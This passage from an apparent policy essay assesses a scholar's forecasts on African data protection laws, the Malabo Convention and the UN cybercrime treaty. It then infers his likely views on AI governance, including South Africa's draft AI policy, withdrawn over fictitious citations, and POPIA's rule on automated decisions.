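His claim about data protection has dated faster than his claim about surveillance, because data protection laws are no longer rare. By February 2021, about 30 of the African Union's 55 member states had one. Nigeria passed a full data protection act in 2023, and Ethiopia did so in 2024. In August 2026, Liberia's telecommunications minister announced that the president had signed a Cybercrime Act and a Data Protection Act, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026). Data protection laws have given Africans some means to enforce their privacy rights, according to Media Defence's *Data Privacy and Data Protection*.

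But a count of laws has the same defect as the ITU's index. South Africa's Act existed for about eight years before its authority could fully enforce it, and other authorities struggle after they open. *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* (Naliaka, 2026) reports that a policy brief for the civil society groups Mzalendo Trust and Oxfam Kenya recommends letting Kenya's data protection authority keep a share of its fines and registration fees, so that it depends less on the Treasury. This would also give the authority a financial interest in issuing fines. In Senegal, which has had a data protection law since 2008, the chair of the parliamentary law committee called in September 2026 for stronger means for data protection authorities across Africa (allAfrica's *Afrique*, 2026).

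A government that represses its opponents may still adopt a good law. African Internet Rights' *Privacy and Personal Data Protection in Africa* (2021), a survey of eight countries, found a gap between legislation and practice. Togo passed a data protection law in 2019 while cracking down on the opposition and reportedly spying on religious and political leaders.

### Was he right about the Malabo Convention?

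The Malabo Convention was the African Union's attempt to give its members a common framework for electronic commerce, personal data and cybercrime. According to Digital Watch's *African Union adopts Malabo Convention*, it requires states to establish data protection authorities and provides for mutual legal assistance, in which one state helps another to investigate. Under the adopted text (African Union, 2014), most organisations must declare their data processing to the national authority and get its permission before more sensitive uses, such as processing genetic data, criminal records or national identification numbers.

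The convention would not have closed the gap that Sutherland found in POPIA. Article 9 covers data on state security, defence and criminal prosecution, except where other laws exempt it. A state can therefore ratify the convention and keep a broad security exemption. The Kenyan brief, which supports ratification, even recommends that Kenya attach a declaration affirming its sovereignty over national security data.

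In 2017 Sutherland wrote that so few countries had ratified the convention that it was "unlikely to come into force". The forecast was wrong, though reasonable at the time, because the convention needed 15 ratifications and only Senegal had ratified it three years after its adoption. Fourteen more states ratified it between 2018 and the spring of 2023. Mauritania submitted the fifteenth ratification that May, and the treaty took effect 30 days later, on 8 June, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's cybersecurity treaty enters into force*.

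Few states have joined since. A status list from the African Union (2024), dated July 2024, shows 16 ratifications, and Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) gives the same number for October 2025. A campaign page, Youth Democracy Cohort's *The Malabo Convention*, gives 20 for 2026 but does not list the countries, so 16 is the safer figure. Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya and Morocco had not signed by July 2024, and Nigeria and South Africa had signed but not ratified. The African Union list dates South Africa's signature to February 2023, so Sutherland appears to have been mistaken when he wrote in 2017 that the country had signed.

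Chatham House attributes the slow progress partly to the convention's design. It combines three subjects that African countries have generally handled in separate laws, and those laws differ in how they define cybercrime and what evidence they accept. Confidence in national law also plays a part. According to the Kenyan brief, many people consider Kenya's own laws more modern than the convention. Kenya's Cabinet approved the convention in 2025, but the National Assembly had not approved it by September 2026.

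Sutherland's forecast was therefore wrong on the question he posed, but he was right to doubt that the convention would bring African states under one set of rules. The spread of national laws also suggests that ratification matters less than he implied. Liberia, for example, had not signed the convention by July 2024 but passed laws on both of the convention's main subjects two years later.

### A newer treaty with more signatures

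African governments have been quicker to sign the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria joins global agenda against cybercrimes* lists 21 African states among the first 72 signatories, including South Africa, Nigeria and Egypt. But signing does not always lead to ratification. South Africa signed the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime in 2001 and had still not ratified it when Sutherland wrote.

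Chatham House expects the UN convention to face some of the same difficulties as Malabo. The UN convention deals mainly with crimes that depend on computers, such as hacking, whereas Nigeria and Egypt also criminalise a wider range of conduct that computers merely make easier. Countries will have to reconcile these definitions before they can readily exchange evidence.

The need for cooperation is growing. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) cites an INTERPOL report, based on information from 36 countries, which found that reported cybercrime losses in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million, and that AI played a part in 55% of reported cases. Whitehead (2026), in *INTERPOL Ties AI to 55% of African Cybercrime*, considers it a harder problem that the continent's treaties are older than the technology. allAfrica's analysis is closer to Sutherland's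 view, arguing that Africa has legal frameworks but lacks institutions that can work together under pressure. Its main example is a 2025 INTERPOL operation in which police from 18 African countries and Britain made 1,209 arrests and recovered $97.4 million. Several of the larger African states had not ratified Malabo at the time, so police can evidently cooperate without it.

The UN convention could help investigators, but it does little to address Sutherland's concerns about surveillance and may make them more pressing. It requires states to let their authorities collect traffic data in real time and, for serious crimes, intercept the content of communications. It leaves most of the safeguards to each country's own law, which in South Africa includes RICA.

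## What has he said about artificial intelligence?

Sutherland has said very little about AI and has no known publication devoted to governing it. The nearest is an article in the political science journal *Politikon*, published online in November 2019 and in print in 2020. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Sutherland, 2019) examined South Africa's policy on a group of technologies that included AI. He soon returned to telephone prices with *Data Must Fall* (Sutherland, 2021), on the politics of mobile tariffs in South Africa. None of his titles in LINK Centre's *Governance, Policy & Regulation Featured Publications*, which run from 2011 to 2021, concerns AI. Any view of his on AI rules therefore has to be inferred from his work on other subjects.

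### One label for many technologies

Nkadimeng (2020), then an engineering student, quotes and paraphrases several passages of Sutherland's article in a short essay, *4IR*. According to the essay, Sutherland denies that the 4IR is a revolution and treats it as a term for changes that might come from a mix of technologies, including AI, autonomous vehicles, 3D printing, biotechnology, 5G and quantum computing.

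That matters for policy because these technologies need different things from a government. 5G needs radio spectrum, which the regulator has to assign, while AI needs data, computing power and a steady electricity supply. A single policy for all of them has to involve many departments, and Sutherland wrote that "complex policies have proved difficult for South African governments" to develop and implement.

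He thought several conditions were missing. A shortage of skilled labour was one reason why companies did not bring manufacturing to the country. On infrastructure, he complained that the government changed its laws slowly and drafted them badly, that Parliament scrutinised them inadequately and that regulation was weak. He also thought the country relied too heavily on state-owned enterprises that the government controlled and financed poorly. (The best known of these is Eskom, the electricity company, which was rationing power in 2019.)

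These are mostly the same complaints he made in his telecoms studies, applied to a broader policy. In the passages that Nkadimeng reproduces, Sutherland does not propose how to regulate AI or judge the presidential commission that was then working on the subject. Nkadimeng also recommends that South Africa concentrate on the industrial Internet of Things, but that idea seems to be the student's own rather than Sutherland's.

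### The commission and Gillwald's criticism

Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, popularised the term "Fourth Industrial Revolution" in 2016. President Cyril Ramaphosa took it up, and in April 2019 he announced a commission of 30 members to guide policy, according to The BRICS Post. He chaired the commission, with the AI researcher Tshilidzi Marwala as deputy, according to Polity's *President Cyril Ramaphosa receives draft diagnostic report on the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019). That statement, dated 8 November 2019, concerned a draft. Sutherland's article appeared online twenty days later, so he was not assessing the commission's final advice. The government released the full report, of more than 220 pages, in October 2020, and the Cabinet accepted its recommendations, according to Brainstorm's *4IR a broken capitalist dream?* (2021).

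The commission was much more hopeful than Sutherland. According to *Opportunities of Reinforcement Learning in South Africa's Just Transition* (2024), it recommended ways of using the 4IR to meet South Africa's economic and climate goals, and singled out AI as having especially significant potential. The commission's report, published by the South African Government, has one chapter on government as "director" of techno-industrial outcomes and another on government as their "regulator". Both roles require abilities that Sutherland thought the state lacked.

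The commission also recommended a national AI institute, which the government launched with two universities in 2022. This is slight evidence against his pessimism, though opening an institute is much easier than fixing the electricity supply.

Alison Gillwald, then head of Research ICT Africa, criticised the enthusiasm on different grounds. In *Fourth Industrial Revolution no quick fix*, Gillwald (2019) argued that the hype was distracting South Africa from redressing inequality and creating the conditions for an inclusive digital economy. She added that the previous wave of computing gave no reason to assume technology would raise wages or productivity. In *4IR in SA is too important*, published that July, she complained that hardly anyone had examined the concept critically.

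In *South Africa must harness technology* (2019), published by Stuff and also carried by TechCentral, Gillwald asked whether the commission's industry-dominated working groups could produce a result in the public interest. The groups were also repeating a six-year White Paper process that the government had yet to implement. Gillwald partly blamed the unreliable donor funding for public interest research, which left South Africa to fall back on blueprints from international lobbies, industry associations and private foundations.

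Both critics thought South Africa had borrowed an idea without doing the groundwork, but they might disagree about the remedy. Gillwald wanted an overarching digital policy to coordinate departments that had each written their own. Research ICT Africa's *Public lecture* (2019), the notice for an event with Gillwald, likewise called for a "transversal strategy" covering the entire digital ecosystem. That is the kind of complex policy that Sutherland said South African governments handle badly. His cybersecurity study partly supports both views, since the departments needed coordination but a shared framework failed to provide it.

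### A borrowed AI law under his tests

Sutherland has not applied his findings to AI law, so what follows is an inference from his work on telephones, cybersecurity and privacy. A country might copy the European Union's AI Act and have its telecoms regulator enforce it. A mobile lender there might use an AI model, bought abroad and trained on phone records, to decide who gets a loan. The EU Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so the developer of such a system must document how it works, check the quality of the data and design it so that people can oversee it.

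Sutherland would probably ask whether anyone had adapted the law. The EU Act depends on institutions outside its text. European standards bodies turn its general duties into technical specifications, and a central AI Office and a board of national authorities help countries apply it consistently. In his 2016 paper on independent regulators, Sutherland observed that EU directives and networks of regulators had reinforced the independence of national telecoms authorities, and that the original American model came with complex checks and balances. A country that copies only the Act's text gets none of this institutional support. An adapted law might put the main duties on the local lender, whom the regulator can reach, and fewer on a developer on another continent.

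An AI regulator would also need funding. A telecoms regulator can often cover its costs from licence and spectrum fees, but nobody needs a licence to run an AI model. The money would have to come from the treasury or from a levy on telephone companies, which would object to paying for AI regulation. Money in the first year's budget would be better evidence that a government intends to regulate than the statute itself. South Africa, for example, legislated for a cyber inspectorate but left it unstaffed.

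Even if the regulator has the money, it needs staff who can check the lender's claim that its model treats applicants fairly. They must obtain the data, run the model on comparable applicants from different regions or language groups, and compare how often it wrongly refuses them. Engineers who manage radio frequencies cannot easily do this work. The regulator could make the lender pay for an outside audit, but it would still need someone who can judge the audit's quality.

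The regulator's independence matters if the lender belongs to a telephone company in which the state holds shares. A ruling against the model would then cost the government money, the same conflict of interest that arose in Kenya over Safaricom. The applicant and the lender would also need a court that could correct the regulator, since Sutherland treats appeals and parliamentary oversight as separate forms of accountability.

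Parliament would need figures on how many systems the regulator examined, how many complaints it received and how often it ordered a change. The EU Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a faithful copy would leave those systems out of the figures and reproduce the gap that Sutherland found in POPIA.

AI differs from telecoms in ways that weaken the comparison. AI doesn't depend on scarce licences, so ministers have fewer valuable permissions to sell, and corruption is more likely to arise when governments buy AI systems. Regulators also can't threaten to revoke a licence that a foreign company never held.

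Sutherland's own material also gives some reason to pass a law early. POPIA was slow to take effect, but its regulator has since enforced it, even against the state. A copied AI law could eventually be enforced in the same way, if the systems it describes are still in use by then.

### Strategies first, laws later

Most African governments have not reached the stage that this example assumes. In January 2024, Musoni expected a continental strategy to be the year's major milestone (*Envisioning Africa's AI governance landscape in 2024*), and the African Union endorsed one that July. It encourages member states to write national strategies but is not binding. Yilma and Wodajo find that African policy documents on AI have put considerable emphasis on how the technology could help with the continent's social and economic problems (*Strategy as governance*, 2026).

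A strategy gives citizens no enforceable rights and regulators no new powers, so Sutherland's questions about money and skills apply already, but those about independence and appeals hardly do yet. *Artificial intelligence readiness in fragile states* reviews the literature and identifies management support, regulation and institutional capacity as the weakest areas in African and fragile states. This agrees with the inference from Sutherland's work, though the paper's main case, Somalia, is extreme. Private telecoms companies there have taken over functions that normally belong to a state, including much of the payments system, so putting a Somali public regulator in charge of AI rules would achieve little without those companies' cooperation.

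Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, argue that global governance will not be enough and that African states need stronger regional and national responses. The slow ratification of the Malabo Convention suggests that the national responses will have to come first.

### South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

South Africa got as far as a draft national AI policy, published for comment on 10 April 2026. The draft took its risk-based approach from the EU. It proposed seven new bodies, including an AI regulatory authority, an ombudsperson and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI when liability was unclear. The drafters modelled the fund on the Road Accident Fund, which has had financial problems for years, and did not settle the structure of the regulatory authority. They scheduled the first phase of the work for 2025/26, a financial year that had ended ten days before publication.

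The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft policy on 26 April, after sixteen days. The news outlet News24 had found that several of the academic journals the draft cited were fictitious, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that officials had included AI-generated citations without checking them, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). In June the Cabinet approved the withdrawal so that the department could rework the policy, SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports.

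The replacement is due to go before the Cabinet by March 2027, months after the promised date, and the public will be able to comment only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. On 24 November, Whitehead (2026) reported in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that officials had told Parliament's communications committee they had no mandate to brief it on the new draft. Committee members were by then considering a dedicated AI Act.

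Sutherland's 2019 complaints about poor drafting and inadequate parliamentary scrutiny fit this episode closely. But journalists found the false references within about two weeks, and the minister withdrew the policy the day after the committee's chair publicly demanded it. Sutherland's telecoms studies contain few examples of a government correcting itself that quickly. A false reference is much easier to expose than a bribe or an idle inspectorate, so the episode is weak evidence that the press and Parliament would catch failures of enforcement.

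### The rule on automated decisions

South Africa already has one legal rule that applies to many AI systems. Section 71 of POPIA prohibits subjecting a person to a decision with legal or substantial effects if the decision is based solely on automated processing that builds a profile of that person. Such a profile might cover, for example, creditworthiness, performance at work, health or conduct.

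An exception for contracts would matter to the mobile lender. A lender may approve a loan automatically, because the applicant gets what they asked for. If the system refuses the loan, the lender must have safeguards. These include giving the applicant a chance to object and enough information about the logic behind the decision to make that objection.

Kenya's and Nigeria's data protection acts contain similar rules, and so does the Malabo Convention. The idea came from a 1995 European directive, so this is another case of policy diffusion, but authorities already exist to enforce these rules. A properly funded data protection authority might help the refused borrower more than a new AI law would. This approach would also avoid some of the difficulty that Sutherland sees in complex policies, because the government would extend a working institution instead of staffing seven new ones.

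The rule doesn't cover AI that causes harm without profiling anyone, such as a faked video of a candidate, and it is subject to POPIA's national security exemption. It applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender could try to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The Information Regulator would then have to show that the employee approved refusals without properly reviewing them, which would take the kind of investigative skill that Sutherland found to be scarce.
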